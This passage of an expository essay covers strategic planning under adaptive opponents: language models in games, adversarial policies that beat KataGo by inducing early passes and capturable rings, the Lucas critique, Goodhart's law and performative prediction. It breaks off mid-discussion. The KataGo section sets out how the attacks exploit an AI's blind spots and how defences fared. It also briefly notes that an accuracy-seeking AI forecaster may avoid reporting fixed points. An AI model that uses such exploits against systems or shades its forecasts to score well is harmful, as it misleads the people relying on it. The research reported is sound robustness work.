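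The researchers also computed equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games. The five strongest language models broke even against equilibrium play, averaging −0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. That is impressive for games the models had never seen, but an opponent who adapts could still beat them. Holmes would also break even against the equilibrium Moriarty if he got off at Canterbury every time, but a Moriarty who noticed would always catch him. Likewise, the strongest language model almost always gives the same answer in the same situation. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent who exploited such habits would gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from the top models. But the estimate assumes that the models' other moves follow the equilibrium, so the true figure may be higher.

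*GENSTRAT* hardly tests adaptation, because each match was a single deal and the players had no memory of earlier matches. Reasoning about the opponent was not associated with better results, perhaps because one deal gives players so little to reason from.

*Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in a war game that gives the opponent more time to react. Two models command equal armies on a map of hexagons and see only what is near their own units. When the game waited for each player, the models that reasoned at length did best. Kimi K2 Thinking won all its matches, while Kimi K2 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, won 14%. When the game ran in real time, slow reasoners often lost to faster models because the enemy kept moving while they thought. Both versions of Kimi K2 had the same rules and could see equally far, so the gap between them in the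 turn-based game is evidence against the specification thesis, although their training also differed. These models are now about a year old or more, and newer ones may reason well more quickly.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

Go has two players with opposed interests and known moves, so the minimax theorem guarantees that at least one side has an unbeatable strategy. If draws are possible, both sides may have one. Nobody can compute such a strategy, so programs approximate it through self-play. Because the practice opponent keeps improving, many people reasonably expected the resulting programs to be nearly impossible to exploit.

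In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers added a simple rule to prevent this and trained again. The second adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

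The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo simulated 4,096 lines of play per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. The attack still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million lines per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. Yet the adversary is so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo program online in more than 90% of games.

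Strictly speaking, this counts against the specification thesis, because KataGo had a perfect model of Go and the fault was in how its network evaluated positions, which is part of the search. But about 2,400 times as much search only reduced the adversary's win rate from 97% to 72%. KataGo lacked experience against an opponent unlike itself.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. The original adversary then stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One had an attacker and a defender take turns improving over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the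 board more directly. The table shows how often newly trained attacks won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the same research.

| Defence | Highest win rate | Win rate against 65,536 simulated lines per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attacks | 92% | 27% (December 2023 version), 56% (May 2024 version) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 90% | 42% |
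| Vision transformer | 78% | 78% |

Most of the reliable attacks were new variations on the ring. People find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but the programs had learned to resist only particular rings. Training an attack often took less than a tenth of the computing that went into the program it defeated.

The defenders have one advantage, which is that learning to resist a known attack takes less computing than finding it. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a program might become safe if it trained against enough different attacks. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, reduced the ring attack's success from 70% to 24% by mixing two types of network. But they measured this on 24 existing games, and defences that work on old attacks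 have repeatedly failed when the attacker could train again.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 without any such trick. He had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and lost the first game badly. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Guangzhou newspaper report, says that he then gave up his aggressive plan. He opened the second game with a long standard sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won the last game by avoiding fights and protecting his lead, according to the Shanghai news site 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The match was only three games, and Shin had five hours per game while KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Still, Shin changed his approach after one defeat, while KataGo doesn't learn from the games it plays in a match.

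A company's planner would be harder to attack than KataGo in some ways. The researchers could play KataGo as often as they liked, and it never changed while they trained against it. A company can change its planner after one bad surprise. Rivals usually can't practice against the planner, but they could if the company relied on a commercial AI system that they could also rent.

### Moves missing from the table

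The Go attackers could only place stones or pass, so every move they made was on KataGo's list. Outside games, opponents can add moves to the list. Suppose Moriarty sends an accomplice to Canterbury and goes to Dover himself. The payoff table gains a row with 100 in both columns. Holmes's percentages had guaranteed that Moriarty would average no more than 40, but Moriarty now gets 100 against them. Solving the enlarged game doesn't help Holmes, because both his moves lose. He needs a new move of his own, such as sailing from another port.

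This is mainly a problem of unlisted possibilities. Randomizing, regret matching and self-play protect a player against an opponent who switches between listed moves, but none of them covers an unlisted move. An adaptive opponent makes the problem worse. A biologist can use past catches to estimate the chance of catching a new species because fish don't react to what the biologist has caught. A rival may look for moves the planner has left out, so the rate of past surprises may be a poor guide to the chance of another.

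Many surprises involve a move that the defender already knew about. In May 1940 German tanks attacked France through the Ardennes, a hilly forest. French commanders knew the route, and a French map exercise in 1938 had suggested that an attacker could get through it in about 60 hours, but the high command didn't believe the result. The army could have corrected that mistake by reasoning better from facts it already had, whereas planners can discover a move they don't know about only by imagining or observing it.

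Most experiments that change the list of available moves have removed moves. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes an attacker that blocked some of a self-play program's moves in a small form of poker. The program lost 0.58 on average when it had not trained under the restriction. Retraining it from scratch under the same restriction increased the average loss to 2.71, and the attack generally did more damage when the opponent was also learning. Adding a move is a different problem because it may also give the planner new replies.

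If the game repeats, a planner can add the new move to its model after seeing it once and solve the game again. But the appliance firm may not get a second chance if the market leader responds by buying the firm's only distributor. The firm could have asked a language model beforehand how the leader might respond, and the answers would probably have included that purchase. However, the leader can ask the same language model the same question, and it has good reason to choose an answer that the firm seems unprepared for.

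## The Lucas critique and policies that change behaviour

The market leader would buy the firm's distributor to hurt the firm, but people who mean a planner no harm can also make its forecasts wrong. When a government changes a tax or a shop starts holding weekly sales, people notice and adjust what they do, so records of their earlier behaviour become a poor guide to what they will do next.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised the large statistical models that governments were using to choose economic policy. Modellers estimated from past data how households and firms respond to incomes, prices and taxes, then changed the policy in the model to predict its effects. Lucas pointed out that those responses depended on what people expected of the policy then in force. A different policy would change their expectations and therefore their responses, so the simulations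 could provide "no useful information" about its effects.

Lucas claimed little originality and credited Frank Knight, Milton Friedman and John Muth. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) traces his motivation to an argument by Friedman and Edmund Phelps about inflation and unemployment, which is also the simplest example of the critique.

### Buying jobs with inflation

Suppose that unemployment in some country follows the rule

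unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in per cent. For decades the government has aimed at 2% inflation, and everybody expects 2%, although the actual rate wanders a little above and below. A statistician who has records of inflation and unemployment, but none of expectations, will find that

unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation.

This line fits the records perfectly. A planner who wants 4% unemployment therefore chooses 6% inflation, and the plan works in the first year. Suppose people then close half the gap between expected and actual inflation each year.

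| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment | Forecast from the original line | Forecast if the line is corrected each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 6% | 5% | 5.5% | 4% | 5% |
| 4 | 6% | 5.5% | 5.75% | 4% | 5.5% |

Unemployment returns to 6%, and inflation is three times as high as before. If people had known about the new policy and believed in it from the start, unemployment wouldn't have fallen at all. Going back to 2% inflation while people expect 6% would raise unemployment to 8%.

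The last column shows a forecaster who shifts the line each year by the previous year's error. The errors shrink from 1 point to 0.5 and then to 0.25, but the line still implies that an extra point of inflation permanently lowers unemployment by half a point. Lucas noticed that real forecasters did much the same. They ignored data from before 1947, kept re-estimating their equations and adjusted them after a run of errors. He accepted that their short-term forecasts were good and would probably improve, but denied that this was evidence for their advice on long-term policy.

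The planner could try to keep inflation ahead of expectations. If people expect whatever happened last year, holding unemployment at 4% takes inflation of 6%, then 10%, 14% and 18%. Lucas's own version of the example contains a further obstacle. Sellers see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When their price rises, they have to guess whether demand for their goods has grown, in which case they should produce more, or all prices are rising, in which case they shouldn't. Their response to a surprise is proportional to

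*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²),

where *τ*² measures how much prices vary between markets and *σ*² how unpredictable the general price level is. If the two are equal, the fraction is one-half. If an erratic policy triples *σ*², the fraction falls to one-quarter and the same surprise has only half its former effect. So even the 0.5 in the first equation, which looks like a fixed fact about the country, may depend on the policy. Lucas had compared 18 countries in 1973 and found that surprises had almost no effect on output in Argentina and Paraguay, where total spending was by far the most volatile. That fits the theory, although two countries are not many.

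### Behaviour as a function of the rule

The models that Lucas criticised had the form

*y*′ = *F*(*y*, *x*, *θ*, *e*).

Here *y* is the state of the economy now and *y*′ its state in the next period, *x* lists the government's settings, such as tax rates, and *e* stands for chance events. The numbers in *θ* describe how people behave, for instance how much of an extra pound they spend. Modellers estimated *θ* once and held it fixed while they tried out different settings. Lucas replaced this with two equations:

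*x* = *G*(*y*, *λ*, *n*)

*y*′ = *F*(*y*, *x*, *θ*(*λ*), *e*)

The new symbol *λ* describes the government's rule for choosing its settings, and *n* covers its random departures from that rule. Changing the rule now changes both the settings and *θ*(*λ*), the way people behave. In the inflation example, *λ* is the average inflation rate that the policy produces, and the constant in the statistician's line is 6 + 0.5*λ*, which is 7 under the old policy and 9 under the new one.

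Lucas distinguished this problem from ordinary estimation error. The statistician's line described the country exactly under the old policy, and another thousand years of records under that policy would only have confirmed it. But the true relationship changed when the policy did. More search would not have helped either, since a solver given the line would have recommended 6% inflation at once. The planner needed either records of how people behave under other policies or a theory of how they form expectations.

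This supports premise 5 of the specification thesis, that a model stops being accurate because people change their behaviour, but only for models that leave out *θ*(*λ*). A planner who knew how behaviour depends on the rule could predict the effects of a new rule. Lucas thought this kind of forecasting was "scientifically more demanding" but possible.

### A tax credit that works better than forecast

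One of Lucas's examples is an investment tax credit, which refunds part of what a firm spends on equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such tax changes assuming that firms regard every change as permanent. But governments wanted to use the credit temporarily, in bad years, to get firms to buy equipment sooner.

Suppose a firm whose capital costs 14% a year buys a machine for 100, and the machine loses 15% of its value in a year. By the end of the year the firm has spent 114, including the cost of capital, and holds a machine worth 85, so a year's use costs 29. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price to 90, but it also lowers the value of the used machine by 10%, because next year's buyers will get the credit on new ones. The year's use then costs 26.1, a saving of only 2.9. If the credit lasts just one year, the firm pays 90 and still holds a machine worth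 85, so the year's use costs 17.6.

The table applies Lucas's formula to this machine, leaving out the tax on profits.

| What firms expect | Cost of a year's use without the credit | Cost with the credit | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The credit is very unlikely, but permanent if it comes | 29.0 | 26.1 | 2.9 |
| It is off for five years on average, then on for one | 30.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 |
| It is on every other year | 37.5 | 17.6 | 19.9 |

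The extra equipment firms want is proportional to the fall in cost, so the effect of a 10% credit differs from row to row. Hall and Jorgenson's method corresponds to the first row, so it would underestimate the effect by a factor of about 4.5 in the second row and 7 in the third. The cost without the credit also rises down the table, because a firm that expects a credit next year has good reason to postpone its purchases.

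Lucas warned that these figures are rough. They assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and slower adjustment would probably make the factors smaller. They also assume that firms know the government's rule. When the United States introduced its credit in 1962, firms had no earlier pattern to learn from, and Lucas doubted that anyone could work out what they had expected.

### Citizens, opponents and Goodhart's law

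Firms that buy machines during a temporary credit are doing what the government wants, and more of it than the forecasters predicted. Unlike Moriarty, who gains whatever Holmes loses, taxpayers do not always gain at the government's expense, so the minimax theorem does not apply and no equilibrium strategy guarantees the government a particular result. But the government often benefits from being understood, while Holmes must keep the result of his random draw secret. People respond predictably to a rule they know. If policy changes without explanation, they work it out slowly and in ways that are hard to forecast. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

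The critique also overlaps with Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. In this original form, the law is close to what Lucas argued a year later, though Lucas specified that the breakdown happens because people's best decisions depend on the policy they expect.

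The popular version of Goodhart's law, about measures that people aim for, describes a different kind of failure. Suppose a health service judges hospitals by how long patients wait for a first appointment. Hospitals can offer every patient a quick first appointment and then a long wait for treatment, so the measure improves while patients are no better off. In the inflation example, nobody manipulated the unemployment figures, which were just as accurate at the end as at the beginning. The Lucas critique applies even when every measure is sound. It also differs from the problem of forecasts that come true or fail because people respond to them, since it concerns how people respond to the policy itself.

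### Modelling what policy leaves alone

Lucas's followers tried to build models out of quantities that policy doesn't alter, which economists call policy-invariant or "deep" parameters. These are usually tastes, such as how much people value spending now over spending later, and technology, such as how quickly machines wear out. The modeller specifies these parameters and a policy rule, then calculates the best choice for each household and firm. The calculation produces *θ*(*λ*) for any rule the modeller wants to try, including rules no government has used. It usually assumes rational expectations, Muth's term for expectations that match the true probabilities.

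The method works well for the single machine, because wear of 15% a year is a fact of engineering and only the expected credit changes from row to row. It is much harder to apply to an entire economy, because modellers have to simplify, and the simplified parameters may still depend on policy.

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, estimated a model of this type on American data but let its parameters drift. They found strong evidence that the parameters had changed, and that those describing how firms and households set prices and wages moved with inflation. Many such models assume a fixed chance that a firm can change its price in any given quarter. If firms reprice more often when inflation is high, that chance reflects behaviour that depends on policy, rather than tastes or technology, and Lucas had told modellers not to treat such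 behaviour as fixed.

Averaging over different kinds of people causes a similar problem. In *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Policy-(In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters*, Chang, Kim and Schorfheide simulated an economy of varied households that can't insure themselves against every misfortune. They then fitted a standard model with one representative household to the simulated data. The model's estimates of tastes and technology changed with tax and spending policy, even though the actual tastes and technology in the simulation stayed the same. The resulting errors in predicting policy effects were large compared with the model's own margin of error, so that margin would have given a planner little warning.

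Estrella and Fuhrer (2003), in *Are Deep Parameters Stable?*, tested models in which people look ahead against simpler ones that only extrapolate from the past. Some of the forward-looking models seemed less stable than the simpler ones, which also fitted the data better. A planner may therefore do better with a crude model that fits the data than with a principled one that doesn't, at least for policies similar to past ones. For unfamiliar policies, the planner needs some theory of how people will adapt, and economists don't yet have a reliable one.

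### Evidence from past changes of policy

If the critique matters in practice, the old statistical relationships should have broken down whenever governments changed their rules. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence for the critique. Many studies had used a test of "super exogeneity", which looks for cases where a policy variable began to behave differently but people's responses to it stayed the same. Ericsson and Irons found such a case in Britain's demand for money. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000) pooled results from the literature and likewise found that support for the critique disappeared once it discounted studies with questionable models.

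These results would be damaging if the tests could detect the problem. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, checked this with a simulated economy built so that the critique mattered. The super-exogeneity test failed to detect it in samples of the size economists usually have. Such tests also tend to assume that random shocks were equally large before and after the policy change. When that is false, they can indicate that a relationship is stable even though it has shifted.

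Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, asked why simple models often appeared stable when estimated across periods in which the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, responded differently to inflation. One study he cites estimated that the Fed raised interest rates by 0.81 points for each point of inflation between 1960 and 1979, and by 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997. Rudebusch simulated economies whose people looked ahead to different degrees and knew the Fed's rule. Each simulation ran for 30 years under an early rule and 30 under a later one. He then fitted a simple backward-looking model to the results and tested whether its coefficients had changed at the halfway point.

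The test was set to report a change 5% of the time when there was none. In the forward-looking economies, where the numbers had changed, it typically reported a change in about 6% of simulations and never in more than 16%. When Rudebusch made the economy about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the highest figure rose to 45%. Like Lindé, Rudebusch found that the tests miss real changes, but also looked at the size of the changes and judged most of them too small to matter. The simple model's predictions of how inflation and output respond to a shock hardly depended on which rule had generated the data.

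That is good evidence that the critique made little difference to many forecasts in the period he studied, but weaker evidence about long-term plans. In one of his economies, the share of past inflation that carries over into present inflation was 0.90 under one rule and 0.72 under another. Other things equal, a lasting push to inflation would eventually grow to 1/(1 − 0.90) = 10 times its size under the first rule and only about 3.6 times under the second. Rudebusch also had to leave out the most extreme policies. In his model, a central bank that raises interest rates by only 0.81 points for each point of inflation eventually loses control of prices, so he increased that figure to 1.1 and adjusted the later figure to 2.1. He warned that a model that had worked through past policy changes might still be unsuitable for rules outside that experience.

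The 1970s are the obvious historical case. Between 1969 and 1975, American unemployment rose from 3.5% to 8.5% and inflation rose from about 5.5% to about 9%, although the old trade-off implied that one would fall as the other rose. Lucas observed that the statistical models roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation but missed the later worsening of the trade-off. Changed expectations probably explain part of this, but oil prices also quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which would have raised both unemployment and inflation anyway.

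### How large a change is too large

Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, asked which policies a central bank can safely evaluate with a model that ignores changes in expectations. In their simulated economy, the money supply grows at about 3% a year under one regime and 13% under another. People see how fast money is growing but not which regime they are in, so they update their beliefs about the regime by Bayes' rule. Leeper and Zha separated a policy's direct effect, with beliefs about the regime held fixed, from the effect it has by changing those beliefs.

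The table shows four monetary expansions and their effects on output after four years. Each monthly push is in units of an ordinary monthly shock to the money supply, and each effect is in units of the normal variation in the direct effect.

| Expansion | Direct effect | Effect of changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| ⅔ of a unit a month for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 8 units a month for 4 months | 0.22 | −0.17 |
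| ⅓ of a unit a month for 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| ⅔ of a unit a month for 48 months, with the two regimes closer together | 3.32 | −0.06 |

The first two expansions both total 32 units. The small, persistent one gradually convinced people that the regime had changed, and the effect on output disappeared. The large, brief one convinced them almost immediately, but they changed their minds again when it stopped. It still produced substantial belief effects in the first months, so a planner concerned with the next quarter should be wary of it too. In the last row, Leeper and Zha based the regimes on American data, with growth of 6.4% and 9.4%. People then had no reason to change their beliefs, and the simple model was almost right.

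Leeper and Zha turned this into a warning score, which divides a policy's direct effect by the normal size of such effects. A score of about 2 or more, positive or negative, means the policy is unlike anything people have come to expect. They applied it to the Fed's position in September 1990, when its main interest rate was 8.2%. Even keeping the rate there for four years scored −7.09 for output, because the Fed would normally have moved the rate as conditions changed.

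Raising the rate by half a point in October and another quarter of a point from November to January scored no more than 1.5 on any measure. According to their model, this modest policy would still have raised the chance of a recession in 1991 from 27% under the Fed's actual path to 53%, and the chance of low inflation over the following two years from 36% to 57%.

The score misses the effect of announcements, because the people in these simulations learn only from what the central bank does. A credible announcement could change people's beliefs immediately, even if the first step was tiny.

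Macroeconomists have since found a way to use past surprises to predict the effects of new rules. An older method imitated a new rule by feeding a model a fresh surprise in every period, which is unrealistic because people would notice the pattern. In the 2020s researchers showed that, in a broad class of models, evidence about how people respond to news of future policy can avoid this problem. A planner that knows the effects of enough different announcements can combine them to reproduce the effects of a new rule without specifying anyone's tastes. This method needs less theory, but it is hard to find enough announcements with measurable effects.

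### From central banks to shops

The plans most at risk are large, lasting changes to a rule that people can see and have reason to care about. Suppose the appliance firm holds one sale a year in its home market, and its records show that a 20% discount doubles that month's sales. One extra sale in June would probably work about as well, because customers wouldn't expect it. A sale every month would not, because customers would learn never to pay full price, just as firms postpone buying machines when they expect a tax credit. Announcing the new policy would make customers adjust sooner, but it would also make their response easier to predict.

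Small changes can add up to a large one. A program that tested each extra sale separately against the firm's records might approve all eleven, even though together they amount to a new rule. To detect this, it would have to track what customers had come to expect, which the sales records don't contain.

The firm could learn more from countries where shops already hold monthly sales. A planner with the histories of many companies and governments could estimate how behaviour varies with the rule, provided it allowed for the other differences between them. An AI that can read far more than any human staff would have a real advantage here. These histories would help least with policies nobody has tried, and a strategist that hopes to outdo the best human organisations will probably want to try some of those.

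The critique barely affects plans that don't depend on what people expect of the planner. When the firm changes how it stacks its warehouse, its toasters still weigh the same. The firm can also rely on its old sales records to predict the result of a single 2% price rise within the range its customers are used to.

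## Forecasts and plans that alter what they describe

A government can change people's behaviour just by publishing a forecast. If ministers predict a fuel shortage, drivers fill their tanks and the pumps run dry. A system is reflexive if predictions or plans about it change its behaviour.

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) uses an invented bank to show how a prediction can make itself true. In 1932 the bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, it fails. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false description of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. A self-defeating prophecy leads people to behave in ways that make it false. If a traffic app forecasts an empty bridge, drivers head for the bridge and fill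 it. Neither effect occurs when astronomers predict the return of Halley's comet, because the prediction doesn't alter the comet's orbit.

Reflexivity also makes the evidence a planner would use to check its model misleading. Merton's main example was white trade unionists who kept Black workers out of their unions because they regarded them as strikebreakers. Many of the excluded workers then had little choice but to take jobs at firms whose staff were on strike, which seemed to prove the unionists right. In industries where unions admitted Black workers, such strikebreaking almost disappeared. More records from the industries that excluded them would never have revealed the mistake. Self-defeating forecasts can instead make an accurate model look bad. The app's record is poor, but it may have been right about how many drivers would have used the bridge if it had published nothing.

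### Whether a published forecast can come true

Morgenstern, who devised the Holmes and Moriarty puzzle, thought reflexivity made economic forecasting impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount his argument that any forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, showed that this doesn't follow. A forecaster who knows how people will react can look for a forecast that is still right after they have reacted. Suppose the app predicts how many cars a minute will cross the bridge, from 0 to 100, and that a published forecast of *f* produces

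*R*(*f*) = 60 − 0.5*f*

cars. A forecast of 60 produces 30 cars and a forecast of 20 produces 50, so both are wrong. A forecast of 40 produces 40.

The general argument can be shown on a square graph, with the forecast along the bottom and the actual traffic up the side, both from 0 to 100. Forecast and traffic are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reaction *R* is a line from the left edge to the right edge. If it stays inside the square, it starts on or above the diagonal, which starts at 0, and ends on or below the diagonal, which ends at 100. If it also has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. A forecast at that point, known as a fixed point, comes true even though everyone has read it. The bridge's line starts at 60, slopes down to 10 and meets the diagonal at 40. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows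 from a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer.

The argument fails if the reaction to the forecast jumps. Suppose 70 cars come whenever the forecast is below 50, and 30 come whenever it is 50 or more. The line drops from 70 to 30 at a forecast of 50 and never meets the diagonal, where the number of cars equals the forecast, so no single forecast comes true.

The cosmologist John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter that Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to choices, because they are discrete. A voter turns out or stays at home, so the result moves in steps. These steps matter little in a large election. If a million voters each change their decision at a slightly different forecast, each step is only 0.0001 percentage points, and some forecast will be right to within about that margin. The objection is much stronger when many people change their decision at the same forecast, or when the outcome is one person's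 decision, as it was for Holmes.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when people trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that, even where a fixed point exists, calculating it from Grunberg and Modigliani's equations requires knowing people's whole reaction to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. If drivers only half-believe the app, the correct forecast changes. This supports the specification thesis, because the hard part is knowing how people will react, not calculating the fixed point from that reaction.

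Palacio-Vera also distinguishes between people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and people who do the same, like depositors in a bank run. A forecast that no depositors will withdraw their money can come true, and so can a forecast that all of them will. A forecaster who cares only about being right therefore has no reason to prefer the first forecast, even though it would save the bank.

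### Retraining on data that the forecast has changed

A forecaster that doesn't know how drivers react to forecasts can still learn from the resulting traffic. The simplest method is to publish a forecast, count the cars and publish that count as the next forecast. The table shows the results of this method for the original bridge and for a second one where drivers react more strongly, with *R*(*f*) = 88 − 1.2*f*. The correct forecast is 40 for both.

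| Day | Forecast, first bridge | Cars | Forecast, second bridge | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 39 | 41.2 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 41.2 | 38.6 |
| 3 | 30 | 45 | 38.6 | 41.7 |
| 4 | 45 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 37.9 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 37.9 | 42.5 |

On the first bridge, each forecast is half as far from 40 cars a minute as the one before. On the second, the first forecast is off by one car a minute, but the gap grows by 20% a day until traffic alternates daily between zero and 88 cars a minute.

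The second bridge can still be predicted, however. If the app starts at 0 and moves its forecast only halfway towards the latest count each time, it publishes 44, then 39.6, then 40.04. The daily swings come from how the app updates its forecasts as well as from the drivers.

Prices can keep rising in a similar way. Suppose that when traders expect a price of *f*, their trading produces a price of 1.2*f* − 8. If everyone expects 40, the price stays at 40. If they expect 41, it rises to 41.2, and if they then expect 41.2, it rises to 41.44. As long as traders expect the latest price to continue, it rises by larger and larger steps until something outside the formula stops it.

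The investor George Soros built his account of financial markets on such feedback, which he calls reflexivity. Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, argues that people act on an imperfect understanding of a situation that their actions then change, and that markets may move away from equilibrium as easily as towards it. He concedes that critics who call this obvious are right "up to a point". He says that he didn't discover reflexivity, but that his ideas deserve attention because economists have ignored it. The idea had a long history. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) mentions several later names for Merton's concept, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" of 1957.

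Soros's defenders credit him with different contributions. *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World* (2013) credits him with explaining how understanding and action feed back into each other. *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory* (2013) emphasises his claim that people can be wrong in ways that nobody can assign probabilities to, a possibility that formal models assume away. This second contribution is more substantial, because the 1954 results assume a known reaction. The price formula already describes how feedback can make a market leave equilibrium, and Soros offers no way to measure the 1.2.

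### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem a general form in machine learning. A program usually learns from data that don't depend on its predictions, but in performative prediction the data depend on which forecasting model people use. *θ* stands for the model's settings, and *D*(*θ*) for the data that appear when that model is in use. The loss measures how wrong the model's forecasts are.

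A model is stable if, on the data it produces, no other model would do better. A model is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it would itself produce. Stability is easier to check because the check requires only the model's own data. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since those data contain no evidence against the model.

Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin, recast here as a loan, shows the difference between a stable forecast and an optimal one. Suppose a bank forecasts that a group of borrowers will default with probability *p* and charges them interest to match. Higher interest makes default more likely, so the true probability becomes 0.6 + 0.2*p*. A forecast of 75% is stable, or a fixed point, because exactly 75% then default. Its average squared error, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0,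 is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% is wrong, since only 76.7% default, but its squared error is 0.1833, the lowest possible. The error is lower because the higher interest pushes more borrowers into default, which makes the group easier to predict. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, make the same point about an AI that answers questions about the future. If its only goal is a high score for accuracy, it may not report a fixed point even when one exists.

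Perdomo and colleagues also proved when repeated retraining reaches a stable model. The condition is

*ε* × *β* / *γ* < 1.

Here *ε* is how far the data move when the model's settings change by one unit, *β* is how strongly a shift in the data pulls on the settings, and *γ* is how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best settings. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so the model converges if this ratio is less than 1. For squared error, *β* and *γ* are equal, so the condition is that *ε* is less than 1. This holds on the first bridge, where *ε* is 0.5, but not on the second, where it is 1.2. If the condition fails, or the loss isn't smooth and curved in the required way, retraining may never settle.

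### Forecasts that survive a jump

Real reactions to forecasts often jump at a threshold. School counsellors, for instance, may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cut-off. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a program can learn forecasts that are right on average, however people react, provided that outcomes stay within a fixed range and the program may randomise. On the bridge where traffic drops from 70 to 30, the app could publish 49.9 on half the days, when traffic would be 70, and 50 on the others, when it would be 30. The average forecast and the average traffic would then both be about 50. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) similarly shows that any learning method whose average regret shrinks to zero reaches a stable solution, possibly a random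 mixture of models, however people react.

These results seriously weaken the claim that reflexivity makes society unpredictable. Some of the methods behind them keep their average error small even when an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

But being right on average is a low standard. Drivers who noticed the difference between 49.9 and 50 would know exactly when the bridge would be busy, although the forecasts themselves were almost uninformative. Perdomo gives an example in which an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if it is higher. A program that mixes forecasts of 50% and very slightly more is right on average, but its squared error is about 0.25, no better than guessing. If it forecast 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01.

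The program also needs many forecasts. For the simplest test, whether the average error is close to zero, Perdomo's bound at 95% confidence works out at

(1 + 4√ln 20) / √*n* ≈ 7.9 / √*n*

after *n* forecasts. Getting it below five percentage points takes about 25,000. An app that issues a forecast every minute would have that many in 17 days, and a company that publishes one every quarter would need about 6,000 years. In practice far fewer would probably be enough, because the bound covers the worst case. The proof also assumes that people keep reacting in the same way, which rivals who learn from experience will not do.

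### What happened to published stock patterns

Finance has one of the best measurements of the size of such a reaction. In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 patterns that academics had reported as predicting which American shares would do well. They compared each pattern's returns during the original study's sample period, between the end of that period and publication, and after publication.

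| Period | Average return, with the original study's figure set to 100 |
|---|---|
| Original study | 100 |
| After the study's data ended, before publication | 74 |
| After publication | 42 |

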